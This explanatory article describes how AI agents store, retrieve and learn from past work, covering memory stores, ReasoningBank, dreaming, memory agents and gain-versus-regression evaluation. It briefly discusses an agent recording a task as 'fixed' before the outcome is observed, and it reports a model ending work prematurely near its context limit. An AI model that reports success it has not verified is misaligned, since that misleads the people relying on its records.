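# Agent memory and continual learning: what AI systems can and cannot rely on past experience to do

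## What does it mean for an AI agent to remember or to learn after release?

Agent memory and continual learning are overlapping fields of AI engineering concerned with how a system built on a language model can use its past work. A language model is a program that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to continue whatever text it receives. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines agents in *Effective context engineering for AI agents* as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM means large language model. In this loop, the model reads the task, chooses an action such as searching a database or editing a file, sees the result, and chooses again until it judges the task done or runs out of budget. An ordinary program called the harness assembles the text the model reads, carries out the actions it chooses, and manages the records.

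Suppose a software company uses an agent on its support desk to repair faulty accounts. On 10 March a customer writes that she cannot log in and that she changed her email address the day before. The agent opens her account record, where the new address looks correct, and sends her a password reset, which never reaches her. It then opens the login service's record and finds the old address still there. It runs a sync tool that copies the account record across and asks her to try again, and she gets in. The agent took five actions, and one of them, the password reset, was wasted. If the next customer reports the same problem, an agent with no memory will have to work out the fix again.

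### Why a released model starts from zero

A model's lasting knowledge is stored in its weights. *Teaching AI to learn*, from the AI news publication Transformer, explains that these are numbers on the connections between a neural network's units, each controlling how strongly one unit influences another. Training adjusts the weights until the network behaves usefully. After release they normally stay fixed, even when a user tells a chat model that it did well. This offers some protection. Transformer points out that if every piece of feedback changed the weights, malicious users could easily make a model racist, and even well-meaning users would probably erode its original training.

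Everything else the model can use must fit in its context window, which Anthropic's *Context windows* describes as all the text a model can refer to while it produces a response, including the response itself. Most current Claude models have a window of one million tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. Instructions, tool descriptions, the conversation so far, tool results and the model's own reasoning can all take up room in it. A larger window only partly helps, because accuracy and recall fall as the window fills.

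Even within a single conversation, the model relies on the harness to supply what was said earlier. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the interface to Claude is stateless by default, so the developer's program resends the whole conversation with every request. The model's tenth reply can take account of the first nine only because they are in the text it has just received. An optional feature, still in beta, lets the server store the conversation between requests, but the server deletes it within an hour of its last use.

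Companies keep records for longer than that. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an account of the company's hosted agent service, describes a session log where the harness records every event. The log is stored outside the context window, and the harness can fetch parts of it. So a complete record of the March repair may well survive, but it has no effect on the next repair until somebody gives it to the model as text or trains the model on it.

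Researchers call such a record a trajectory. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory, write it as a sequence of observations and actions, $\tau = \langle (o_1, a_1), \dots, (o_T, a_T) \rangle$. Anyone who wants to learn from it also needs the outcome, which here is that the customer got in. The same survey gives a formula for the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions:

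$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid I, o_t, m_t)$$

At step $t$ the agent draws its action $a_t$ from a probability distribution that depends on its weights $\theta$, its standing instructions $I$, the latest observation $o_t$, and $m_t$, the information it has retrieved from memory. If the weights and instructions are fixed and there is no memory to draw on, an agent that sees the same complaint twice has the same probability of choosing each action both times. It may do better the second time by luck, but it has learned nothing. For experience to carry forward, the weights, the instructions or the retrieved memory must change.

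### Two routes by which experience persists

The easier route is to change $m_t$. The developer gives the agent a memory store, which is a set of files or a database outside the weights that the agent can write to in one session and read from in another. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a hosted service in which each session starts with a fresh context and loses its state at the end unless the developer attaches such a store. The store appears to the agent as a folder of text documents, which it opens and edits with the same tools it uses for any other file. The agent's instructions include a short description of where to look. The service saves a separate version of a document each time it changes, so a developer can trace who changed what and restore earlier text. It keeps old versions for 30 days, and the recent versions of a live document for longer.

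A store can hold 10,000 such documents, and a session can use eight stores. That can easily be far more text than fits in a context window, so the agent needs a way to find the few documents that matter. Transformer compares a model with notes to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body instead. Like Leonard, the model benefits from a note only when it reads it, and it has no memory to check the note against.

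The other route changes $\theta$. A developer collects trajectories, turns them into training examples, and trains the model further. The support agent's tendency to check the login service's record is then part of the model, so it is present in every session without being looked up and takes no space in the context window. However, the change is spread over a great many numbers, so nobody can read, correct or delete it as they could a line of text. Training on new material can also damage abilities the model already had, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

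An agent's instructions, tools and harness can change too. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, loads a file named CLAUDE.md into the context at the start of its work, so a line added to that file reaches every later session. The support company's engineers could turn the successful part of the March repair into a new tool, or rewrite the harness so that it always fetches the login service's record before the model sees a login complaint. All of these changes are to text or code that a person can inspect and restore, so they resemble changes to the memory store more than changes to the weights.

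Usage varies across the field, and Anthropic defines "agent memory" rather narrowly. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026) that the company uses the term for knowledge that Claude gains from experience and keeps between sessions. This excludes changes to the weights, whatever the model picks up within a single conversation, and compaction, in which the model summarises a conversation that is filling its context window and continues from the summary. Compaction keeps one job going but doesn't necessarily leave anything for the next.

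### A definition of continual learning

A single formula can cover both routes. It comes from *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark from October that tests agents on sequences of related professional assignments. Let $n$ count learning updates. Before update $n$ the agent has weights $\theta_n$ and a persistent state $s_n$, which is everything relevant to its learning that it retains outside the weights, such as memories and saved skills. It also has some experience $e_n$: records of actions and their results, together with any rewards, corrections or other feedback. Then

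$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

The symbol $U_n$ stands for the update procedure, which could be a training run, a fixed rule that saves every transcript, or a request that the model write down what it has found out. When the weights stay fixed, the result is $(\theta_n, s_{n+1})$ and all the learning is in the store. When a developer trains the model and leaves the store alone, the result is $(\theta_{n+1}, s_n)$. An update can draw on one interaction or many, so the support agent might write a note after each repair or a weekly note about a hundred repairs. The agent may also help determine $U_n$. According to the benchmark paper, developers of current products such as Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex set up the memory procedure in advance, and the agent chooses what to keep and reuse within that procedure.

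The paper also separates the agent's state from the state of the world it works in. A record in a company's application belongs to the world, while a summary of that record in the model's context belongs to the agent. At the support desk, the account stays repaired and the customer can log in tomorrow, but the agent has not learned anything from the repair. A comment that the agent leaves in the customer's file is harder to classify, because it is both part of the company's data and a note that the agent will read in later sessions.

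Continual learning originally meant adapting a neural network's weights to one task after another without losing the ability to do earlier ones. Researchers had already documented this kind of forgetting in 1989. For agents, *Continual Learning Exam* defines continual learning as using trajectories and feedback to update the weights, the state outside the model or both, with the aim of improving later work while preserving useful abilities the agent already had.

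In debates about where AI is heading, "continual learner" has a broader meaning and covers any agent that undergoes persistent updates during deployment, meaning while it is in use. An agent either meets this definition or does not, and how efficiently it learns and how much it forgets are separate questions of degree. The updates can be to the harness and tools as well as to the weights or the store, and even a context window that is never cleared might qualify. The broader definition is stricter in one respect, because it requires updates during deployment and the formula does not. A model trained on ten tasks in sequence before release would satisfy the formula but not the broader definition.

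The two usages differ most clearly when learning goes wrong. Suppose the support agent writes down a mistaken fix and applies it to forty accounts. On the broader view, it is a continual learner, though a bad one, because its experience in use has changed it persistently. This is a sensible description, since stored experience can make an agent worse, and a definition that requires improvement makes such cases awkward to discuss. Both usages involve a lasting change to the agent that comes from its experience, and whether that change helps is something to measure.

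### One repair and what its note asserts

Return to 10 March. The customer is logged in and the session is about to end. If the agent is to keep anything, it must choose now, and it does not know which complaints will come next. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) treats this as the basic difficulty of learning from experience: the agent has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what the future holds. Say that it saves this:

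> Login fails after an email change. The login service does not pick up new addresses by itself. Run the sync tool, then ask the customer to try again. This worked on 10 March.

Three weeks later, a second customer reports the same problem. The agent searches its store for login issues, finds the note, runs the sync tool and asks the customer to try again. The note lets the agent take two actions instead of five and avoid a useless password reset, which is why agent memory is attractive.

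The note contains three kinds of claim. One is about a past event (on 10 March the agent ran the tool and the customer then got in), one is about the present (the login service does not pick up new addresses), and one is a prediction that an action will work again. An agent reading the note sees all three stated in the same way, although each rests on different evidence and can turn out false in different ways.

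A claim that something happened is the easiest kind to support, because the trajectory either contains the event or doesn't, and no later change in the company's systems can make the claim untrue. But the claim can be wrong from the start. If the agent had written "fixed" as soon as the sync tool finished without an error, the note would have recorded the agent's opinion of its work. AI Engineer's *Agent Memory*, a guide for developers, warns that an agent's statement that an operation succeeded is no substitute for the observed outcome. Here the agent waited for the outcome, the customer's login, before writing the note.

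A claim about the current state of something goes out of date sooner. If the company's engineers fix the login service in April, the agent's note about login failures will stay the same. Luo and colleagues observe that outdated knowledge often fails without any visible sign. A search for login failures will still find the old note. To know whether the note is still true, the agent has to check the login service as it is today, or at least know when somebody last checked it.

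The claim that an action will work again makes the note useful, but it also needs the most evidence. It assumes that the sync tool caused the recovery, when the customer might instead have found the password reset in her old mailbox and got in that way. It also assumes that the next case is similar in the ways that matter, and a single success gives little idea of what those are. AI Engineer gives an everyday example of the same leap: a user who wants bullet points in one report has not asked for them everywhere. A general rule needs its own evidence and a stated range of cases to which it applies.

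The conditions that matter can include the model itself. Anthropic's engineers found that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, tended to wrap up its work too soon as it neared the limit of its context window. They fixed this by adding a step to the harness that cleared the context. Anthropic reports that when the engineers ran the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5, the tendency was gone and the extra step was no longer useful, even though their account of Sonnet 4.5 was still accurate.

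The result could be worse if the company reversed the sync tool in May, so that it copied the login service's record over the account record. It would still be true that the tool helped on 10 March and that the login service misses new addresses. But an agent that followed the note in June would overwrite the customer's new address with the old one, and she would still be unable to log in. A careful agent could at least compare the note's date with the date of the change. If the company had instead trained the model on the March trajectory, the agent would be more inclined to run the sync tool when it saw this complaint, but it would have no date to check.

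## How do agents store past interactions and turn them into lessons?

The note about login failures can help a second customer only if the harness records what happened in the first repair and the agent saves the note where an agent in a later session will look. That later agent must find the note, read it in time and act on it. If the fix fails, the agent or a person should correct the note. Systems divide this work differently, but most go through the same cycle: record, decide what to write, store, retrieve, place in context, act, update.

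### From a finished repair to a stored note

The harness logs every event, so recording takes no judgement. Using the log is harder. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan et al., 2025) describes raw trajectories as often too long and noisy to apply directly to a new task, so most systems have a model write something shorter.

A memory system also needs rules for when the model writes and what it writes about. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a tool that gives Claude a folder of files to keep between conversations. Developers can tell Claude to record only information relevant to a certain topic. The tool also adds an instruction telling Claude to save its progress as it works because its context might reset at any moment. This guards against losing work, but it also encourages Claude to write notes before anyone knows the outcome. For software projects that run over many sessions, Anthropic recommends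 marking a feature complete only after an end-to-end test, so that the progress file stays trustworthy.

The stored entry can be a line in a text file or a database record with several fields. In ReasoningBank, an entry holds the task description, the original trajectory and up to three lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content. Because the trajectory is stored with the lessons, a person or a model can check the lessons against it. The March note has no link to its trajectory, so a later reader could not tell if the agent had misread the login service's record.

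### Retrieval by similarity

An agent with a small store can list the files and open those with promising names. In Anthropic's example for its memory tool, a user asks for help with a customer service ticket. Claude lists its folder, sees a file of customer service guidelines and another of refund policies, and opens the guidelines. An agent with a larger store needs to search it. A keyword search ranks notes by the words they share with the query, so a search for "login failure" can miss a note about "trouble signing in".

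Embeddings get round this. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a model computes from a text in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. To compare a query $q$ with a memory $m$, the search program usually computes the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(q, m) = \frac{q \cdot m}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert m \rVert}$$

Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose that in June, a customer who has just changed her email address cannot log in. Her complaint has the vector $(1, 0)$. The store holds the March note, with the vector $(0.8, 0.6)$, and a May notice that the sync tool now copies in the opposite direction, with the vector $(0.6, 0.8)$. All three vectors have length 1, so the cosine of any two is the sum of the products of their matching components. The March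 note scores $1 \times 0.8 + 0 \times 0.6 = 0.8$ and the May notice scores $1 \times 0.6 + 0 \times 0.8 = 0.6$. A program that returns only the best match gives the agent the March note, and the agent overwrites the customer's new address with the old one.

The search worked as designed, since the March note is about login failures and the May notice is mainly about a tool. But because the embedding model computed each vector from the text alone, the score doesn't reflect whether a note is true or when it was written. The text of the March note did not change when the engineers reversed the sync tool, so it still scores 0.8.

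A developer can factor the date into the score separately. If the program halves the score of any note more than two months old, the March note drops to 0.4 and the May notice ranks first. But age is only a rough guide to whether anything has changed, so the same rule would also push down a two-year-old note about a refund law that is still in force.

The program could also return both notes and leave the agent to compare them, but adding lessons from more past tasks can lower the agent's success rate. Ouyang and colleagues tested this on 187 tasks in a simulated online shop, using the model Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agent completed 39.0% of the tasks with no memory and 49.7% when it read the lessons from the single most similar past task. With lessons from two, three and four past tasks, its success rate fell to 46.0%, 45.5% and 44.4%. The researchers suggest that the extra lessons brought conflicts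 or noise. With lessons from two past tasks instead of one, the agent completed only about seven fewer shop tasks, so the best number of past tasks to draw on could well differ for another model or another kind of work.

### From retrieval to action

Finding the right note does not guarantee that the agent will follow it. The harness may place the note in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the context, or return it as a search result. It may word the note as a plain statement or as an order.

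*Decision Context* (2026) tests whether agents apply earlier corrections to new situations. Its system turns signals from past behaviour into rules written as commands. On its benchmark, agents with these rules complied 95% of the time on average, compared with 12% for agents using Mem0 and 15% for agents using Zep, two general-purpose memory services. The paper concludes that whether an agent acts on a rule depends on the rule's form, its position and the channel through which it reaches the model, and that the best choices change from one generation of models to the next. The benchmark may have widened the gap, because the system's developers built it to measure the behaviour they were designing for.

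Compliance with lessons also has both benefits and risks. If the harness had turned the March note into "Always run the sync tool when login fails after an email change", the agent would have been more likely to help the second customer in March but also more likely to harm the one in June. ReasoningBank uses a more cautious prompt that presents the lessons as possibly helpful and has the agent discuss, before each action, whether to use each one.

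Acting on a note gives the agent new evidence about it. Anthropic's memory tool lets the agent replace a passage, insert a line, or rename or delete a file. ReasoningBank only adds entries, so a lesson that proves wrong stays in the store beside the one that contradicts it. Editing avoids this, but repeated rewriting can damage the notes in other ways.

### What developers could use in late 2026

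*에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), from the Korean developers' forum PyTorchKR, describes Anthropic's four layers of agent memory: session logs, selected notes, organised knowledge such as a wiki, and a short text that the harness injects at the start of each session. At the support desk, the full transcript of the March repair is a session log, and the five-line account of it is a note. A page on login problems, with links to pages on email changes and the sync tool, would belong to the wiki. The injected text might be a one-sentence instruction to check that page before working on an account.

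Each layer makes up for a weakness in another. The logs hold the evidence, but an agent has to search through them. Short notes are quick to read, but an agent that relies on them alone may take an old misunderstanding as fact. A wiki takes extra computation to build and maintain. Injected text needs no search, but it takes up room in every session, whether or not it is relevant. If it grows too long, it can also make the model worse at following instructions, according to 杨 (2026) in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, an article on the Chinese news site DoNews.

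Anthropic offers two ways to keep such files. With the memory tool, Claude requests each file operation and the developer's program carries it out, so the developer decides where the files are stored and who can see them. In Managed Agents, its hosted service, Anthropic runs the store, and its documentation says several agents can share it. *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* gives the example of a company-wide store that agents can only read, alongside a store for each user that they can also change.

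When agents share notes, two of them may edit the same note at once. Suppose one support agent reads the March note, and another agent changes it before the first can save a correction. The program submitting the first agent's correction can include a hash, a short code computed from the text that agent originally read. The hash won't match the changed note, so the service rejects the update, and the agent has to read the new version before trying again. This prevents one agent from accidentally erasing another's work, but it doesn't determine which agent is right.

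OpenAI's programming agent Codex similarly separates instructions written by people from memories it generates, according to ClawBeat's *Agents memory* (2026), which summarises a developer's analysis. The instructions go in a file called AGENTS.md, and the memories go in separate text files on the user's computer. After a session has settled, one model extracts a raw memory and a summary from it. A second model then merges the new material with the old, removes duplicates and sometimes turns repeated procedures into reusable skills. To find a memory, Codex mostly searches for words in the files and decides how far to look, so it does not need a database of embeddings.

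Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, documents another combination in its tools for building agents. Its sessions keep a conversation history that the agent can search by text, and a separate context memory that the harness adds to the system prompt. When a conversation grows long, the system summarises the older messages but keeps the originals, so the agent can still find details the summary leaves out.

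### Dreaming

Agents usually write notes one session at a time, so a shared store gradually fills with duplicates, contradictions and outdated entries. Anthropic's hosted service has an offline job, which the company calls dreaming, to clean up the store. 机器之心 traces the idea to "sleep-time compute", a proposal by researchers at the company Letta and at UC Berkeley that a model should reorganise its existing context between interactions.

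Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a procedure in which the developer supplies one memory store and the transcripts of 1 to 100 past sessions, chooses a model, and may add instructions about what to focus on. The job, called a dream, copies the store and has the model read the entries alongside the transcripts. The model then writes a new store, merging duplicates, replacing stale or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adding patterns it finds across sessions. The job never changes the original, so the developer can compare the two stores and discard the new one. A dream usually takes a few minutes to a few hours, and its cost rises roughly in proportion to the number and length of the sessions. The feature was still a research preview in late 2026.

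Suppose the support company runs a dream in June on a store that contains the March note, a near copy from three weeks later, and the May notice about the sync tool. Ideally, it would produce a single entry warning agents not to use the tool for login failures. If the transcripts include a successful repair from after the change, the entry could describe that too. 杨 lists other jobs for dreaming, including building a wiki, promoting valuable notes into the injected text, and filling gaps left by several sessions.

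Preferring the latest value fails when that value is wrong. An agent that misread a record in July could write that the sync tool was safe again, and that entry would be the newest in the store. The model can catch such mistakes by checking the transcripts. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) reports that Claude, while playing a Pokémon game, recorded a building as being on the wrong side of a mountain, and that a dream corrected the note by comparing it with the session's verbatim log. A person who already knows what is wrong should edit the entry directly, because Anthropic warns that instructing a dream to change a particular sentence generally has no effect.

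Some developers doubt that this reorganising is worth it. *The bitter lesson for agent memory* (Kumar, 2026), on the blog of the company Hatchery, reports that letting an agent query its own event logs gives the best results on all major memory benchmarks, and that dreaming adds nothing to this for strong models. Kumar proposes delaying compression until query time, when the agent knows what question it needs to answer, although the agent must then repeat the search each time. However, Anthropic's experiments found at least one collection of company documents where a wiki built by dreaming improved on search alone. Both findings could be right, since a question about one past event may need only the log, while a question that draws on hundreds of documents may benefit from work done in advance.

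### What kind of lesson to extract

Several research systems from 2023 and 2024 established the main forms a lesson can take. In Reflexion, the model writes a short reflection on a failed attempt and reads it before trying again. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, saves working programs as skills and retrieves them for new tasks. ExpeL collects successes and failures on training tasks, has a model draw general insights from them, and uses those insights on new tasks.

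Later systems reuse these ideas for longer streams of work. Synapse gives the agent whole trajectories as examples. Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) looks for routines that successful attempts share, such as opening the order list, filtering by date and reading off the total. ReasoningBank extracts more general strategies, from failures as well as successes. For example, Yan and Lee (2026) write in *ReasoningBank*, a blog post about the project, that an agent that stored only procedures might learn to click "Load More", while one that also examined its failures might learn to first check which page it is on, so it does not get stuck loading results forever. Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), published in 2025, keeps its lessons as separate items in a growing playbook. One model role attempts the tasks, another reflects on the results, and a third makes small additions and edits to the playbook.

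Ouyang and colleagues compared three of these forms on 684 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark that uses simulated websites. They gave all the memory systems the same storage and retrieval so that only the extracted material differed. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed.

| What the agent reads | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 40.5 | 46.7 | 41.7 |
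| A past trajectory (Synapse) | 42.1 | 47.7 | 42.6 |
| A workflow (AWM) | 44.1 | 47.6 | 40.8 |
| Strategic lessons (ReasoningBank) | 48.8 | 53.9 | 46.3 |

Storing whole trajectories helped only slightly, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse with workflows than with no memory. Part of ReasoningBank's advantage came from learning from failures. On the shop tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it scored 46.5% when it learned only from successes and 49.7% when it also learned from failures. Adding failures to AWM lowered its score from 44.4% to 42.2%, perhaps because a failed attempt does not contain a routine worth copying. These models date from 2025, and stronger ones may be better at ignoring the useless parts of a trajectory.

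### ReasoningBank step by step

ReasoningBank begins with an empty store and receives tasks one at a time. It has no access to later tasks or to the correct answers. Let $q_i$ be the $i$-th task, $\tau_i$ the agent's trajectory on it, and $L_i$ the lessons that the system extracts. For each new task, the system does the following:

1. An embedding model turns the text of the task into a vector $E(q_i)$.
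2. The system compares this vector with those of all earlier tasks and selects the most similar one, $j^* = \arg\max_{j<i} \cos(E(q_i), E(q_j))$. On the first task there is nothing to select.
3. The harness puts the titles and contents of the lessons $L_{j^*}$ into the system prompt, with the request to consider whether each is relevant.
4. The agent works on the task, for at most 30 steps on WebArena, and produces $\tau_i$.
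5. A judge labels the attempt $y_i$ as a success or a failure. The judge is the same language model as the agent, with a different prompt. On web tasks it reads the request, the trajectory, the final state of the page and the agent's answer.
6. The same model writes at most three lessons. If $y_i$ is a success, the prompt asks why the attempt worked and which strategies might transfer. If $y_i$ is a failure, the prompt asks what went wrong and how to prevent it.
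7. The system appends $(q_i, \tau_i, L_i)$ to the store, without merging or deleting anything.

The search in step 2 compares the current task with past tasks and doesn't search the lessons themselves. An agent handling a login complaint would find the lessons from an earlier login complaint, but it could miss a useful lesson about email changes that came from a billing task.

Judging past interactions and writing lessons from them adds little to total token use. With ReasoningBank, the average task used 53,055 tokens, about 4% more than with no memory. The increase was small because the agent used fewer tokens on the task itself. In one example, an agent with memory took 10 steps to find the best-rated men's shoes, while an agent without memory took 29.

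The judge is the least reliable part of this process. When Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the shop tasks, its labels matched the true outcomes 72.7% of the time, so about 51 of the 187 labels were wrong. After a wrong label, the model treats a failed attempt as a success and explains why it worked, or treats a successful attempt as a failure and explains what went wrong. The same model is both agent and judge, so if it misreads a request while doing the task, it may also misread it while judging.

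Ouyang and colleagues tested how much the judge's accuracy matters by replacing it with simulated judges of known accuracy. The agent's success rate was similar for accuracies between 70% and 90%, and highest with perfect labels. That is encouraging for this benchmark, although an average success rate can hide individual lessons that do harm. The effect may be small because a lesson such as "check that the filter is on before reading the total" is good advice whether or not the attempt behind it succeeded.

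The paper also describes a single case study in which the agent's lessons grow more sophisticated over time, from looking for navigation links to checking results against the task's requirements. Because the system only adds lessons, the agent may still retrieve the simple early ones.

### One label for many actions

Even a perfect judge would leave a harder problem. The label applies to the whole attempt, while a lesson has to pick out the part that mattered. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. If $y(a_1, \dots, a_T)$ is 1 when a sequence of actions succeeds and 0 when it fails, the contribution of action $t$ to this outcome is

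$$\Delta_t = y(a_1, \dots, a_T) - y(a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, a_{t+1}, \dots, a_T)$$

The agent observes the first term because it performed those actions, but it does not observe the second, which is what would have happened if it had left out action $t$. In the March repair, the agent took five actions and the customer logged in. That success alone is consistent with all 32 possible combinations of needed actions, including the one where none were needed because the login service updated itself. For a web task of 30 steps, there are over a billion combinations.

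A model can choose among these using what it saw during the attempt and its general knowledge of how such systems work. The support agent had seen the old address in the login service's record, so it had good reason to credit the sync tool rather than the password reset. But the label neither confirms nor contradicts this reasoning, so every lesson from a single attempt is a guess, though it may be a well-informed one. Failures are no easier to learn from, because a failed attempt can contain nine sensible actions and one mistake, and the lesson may warn against one of the sensible ones.

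Comparing several attempts at the same task makes it easier to guess which actions mattered. If the customer can log in both with and without a password reset, the reset was unnecessary. An extension of ReasoningBank makes five attempts at each task and asks the model which patterns separate the successes from the failures. On the shop tasks, a model then picked the best of the five attempts. The agent scored 55.1% when it drew its lessons from these comparisons and 52.4% when it drew them from each attempt separately, a difference of about five tasks. The attempts usually differ in many actions, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of one action as a controlled experiment would. It also requires restarting the task, which is easy on a simulated website but often impossible with a real customer's account.

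An agent that reads a stored lesson and then succeeds might have succeeded without it. Testing whether the lesson helped requires a no-memory baseline, in which the same agent attempts the same tasks with nothing stored.

### A separate agent that decides when to remind

A correct lesson doesn't help if the agent fails to use it when making a decision. *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, studies this problem within single long tasks. An agent may notice a requirement early on and violate it an hour later while fixing something else, or retry a command it has already seen fail. This can happen even while the information is still in the context window.

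The solution leaves the working agent unchanged and adds a memory agent that monitors it. At every step in the main experiments, the memory agent reads the task description, the last eight messages and a memory bank. The bank has three parts: private notes on progress and risks, stable facts such as requirements and file locations, and a record of what the working agent has tried and how it turned out. The memory agent first updates the bank by saving or deleting entries. It then either writes a short reminder, which the harness adds to the working agent's next call, or writes nothing.

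In one airline task, a customer claimed to have Gold status, but the airline's records listed them as a regular member. The working agent granted compensation based on the claim when it ran without the memory agent, but received a reminder to rely on the verified record when the two ran together.

The memory agent in these tests was Claude Opus 4.6. When the working agent was the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5, its success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 37.6% to 45.9% (from 32 to 39 of 85 tasks). On τ²-Bench, where an agent serves simulated airline, retail and telecom customers, it rose from 55.0% to 61.8%. When Opus 4.6 was also the working agent, the gains were 2.4 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.5 on τ²-Bench.

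Wu and colleagues argue that choosing when to stay silent matters. To test this, they removed or replaced parts of the system and reran Sonnet 4.5 on τ²-Bench. The counts in the table are calculated from their percentages.

| Version | Conversations solved, of 278 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No memory agent | 153 | 55.0% |
| Whole bank shown at every step | 163 | 58.6% |
| Reminders without a bank | 169 | 60.8% |
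| Mem0, a general search-based memory | 169 | 60.8% |
| Bank, with a choice of reminder or silence | 170 | 61.2% |
| Bank, with a reminder at every step | 171 | 61.5% |

Always reminding did as well as reminding selectively. Wu and colleagues attribute this result to ordinary variation between runs and point to an average that weights the three industries equally, where the selective version leads by 64.3% to 63.5%. That lead depends on the airline conversations, where the selective version solved 39 and the always-reminding version solved 36. A difference of three conversations is weak evidence, especially since the same selective setup solved 172 conversations in the paper's main results and 170 here.

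The result for the version without a bank is harder to reconcile with the paper's account, because that version kept no memory and still did almost as well as the full system. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from having a stronger model monitor Sonnet 4.5 as it worked, which would also explain why the gains shrank when Opus 4.6 did the work. The clearest difference between the memory designs is that showing the agent the whole bank at every step helped less than giving it a short reminder.

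Running a large model at every step is expensive, so Wu and colleagues also trained a smaller one, Qwen3.5-27B, to act as the memory agent. Before training, it slightly lowered the working agent's average score on a set of terminal tasks, from 0.709 to 0.693. Training it to imitate the larger model's trajectories brought the score to 0.720, and reinforcement learning, which rewards choices that lead to success, raised it to 0.734. The credit problem arose here too, because one result at the end of a task had to serve as feedback on many decisions to remind or stay silent. The researchers therefore concentrated the training on turns that, based on earlier runs, were likely to affect the outcome. On Terminal-Bench, which they had excluded from training, the trained memory agent raised a larger Qwen model's success rate from 37.6% to 41.1%, or three more tasks out of 85.

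## How much does stored experience improve an agent's work?

Suppose the support company gives its agent a memory store and reports a month later that the agent repairs 95% of faulty accounts. Without a no-memory baseline, we can't tell whether the store helped. Quizzing the agent about past cases wouldn't show this either, because an agent can correctly say what fixed the login failure on 10 March and still send the next customer a useless password reset. *When Does Memory Help* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) points out that the main memory benchmarks, such as LoCoMo and LongMemEval, use questions about long conversations. A good score on them is evidence of recall, but it doesn't show whether the agent acts any differently.

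*8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) recommends using as a baseline an identical copy of the agent that starts each task with its memory wiped. It also suggests tracking accuracy, cost and how often a person has to step in. Tracking cost can reveal some benefits that a success rate misses. In the login example, both repairs succeeded, but the first took five actions and the second took two.

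### Gain, regression and chance

Even a comparison of two success rates can hide a lot. If memory lets an agent solve ten tasks that it used to fail and makes it fail ten that it used to solve, the success rate stays the same. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, therefore count the two kinds of change separately. They first run the agent three times on each task without memory. Let $B_i$ be 1 if it solves task $i$ in at least two of these runs and 0 otherwise, and let $M_{i,t}$ be its result on the same task in trial $t$ with memory. Then

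$$\text{Gain} = \Pr(M_{i,t} = 1 \mid B_i = 0), \qquad \text{Regression} = \Pr(M_{i,t} = 0 \mid B_i = 1)$$

Gain is the rate at which the agent with memory solves tasks it used to fail, and regression is the rate at which it fails tasks it used to solve.

Both rates would be above zero even if the store were empty, because a model's choice of actions is partly random. Imagine an agent with a 90% chance of solving each of 1,000 tasks. In three runs, it will solve about 972 of them at least twice and fail the other 28 at least twice. If the developer runs it once more without changing anything, it will fail about 97 of the 972, an apparent regression rate of 10%, and solve about 25 of the 28, an apparent gain rate of 90%.

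Lee and colleagues deal with this by running the no-memory agent three more times and scoring those runs as if they were runs with memory. In these reruns the agent failed 9.7% of the tasks it had solved before, so a memory system with a regression of 9.7% may have done no harm at all. Let $G$ and $R$ be the gain and regression with memory, $G_0$ and $R_0$ the same rates for the reruns, and $p$ the share of tasks with $B_i = 1$. The change in the success rate that memory brings about is

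$$\Delta = (1-p)(G - G_0) - p(R - R_0)$$

Regression matters more when the agent is already good. If it already succeeds on 80% of tasks ($p = 0.8$), a one-point increase in the regression rate cancels a four-point increase in the gain rate.

This helps explain why some memory systems with real benefits barely raise an agent's score. Lee and colleagues tested ExpeL, AWM and ReasoningBank on eight sets of tasks, including simulated household chores and retail customer service. The gains were 7 to 14 percentage points above the rerun baseline, but regression was about as high as in the reruns or higher. The agent's average score rose from 79.5 without memory to between 80.3 and 81.7, an increase about as large as the ordinary variation between trials. (WikiTrace, the paper's own system, did considerably better by giving the agent access to the evidence behind each lesson.)

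Individual failures are just as hard to interpret. The researchers collected 355 cases, across five memory setups, in which an agent with memory failed a task it had solved in all three runs without memory. A language model compared the runs and found no link between the failure and memory in 171 of the cases.

### Anthropic's experiments

Anthropic published a set of memory experiments in *The components of agent memory* on 6 November 2026. One used Continual Learning Bench (CL-Bench). According to *An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement* (2026), this benchmark runs every sequence of tasks twice, once with the agent's state carried from task to task and once without it as a no-memory baseline, and reports the difference.

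On the benchmark's database questions, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.838 on average with memory and 0.655 without, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.833 with memory and 0.644 without. Memory raised the scores by about 0.18 and 0.19, while switching models changed them by only about 0.01. Database questions are probably a favourable case for memory, since an agent that has worked out what a confusing column means can use that knowledge in many later queries.

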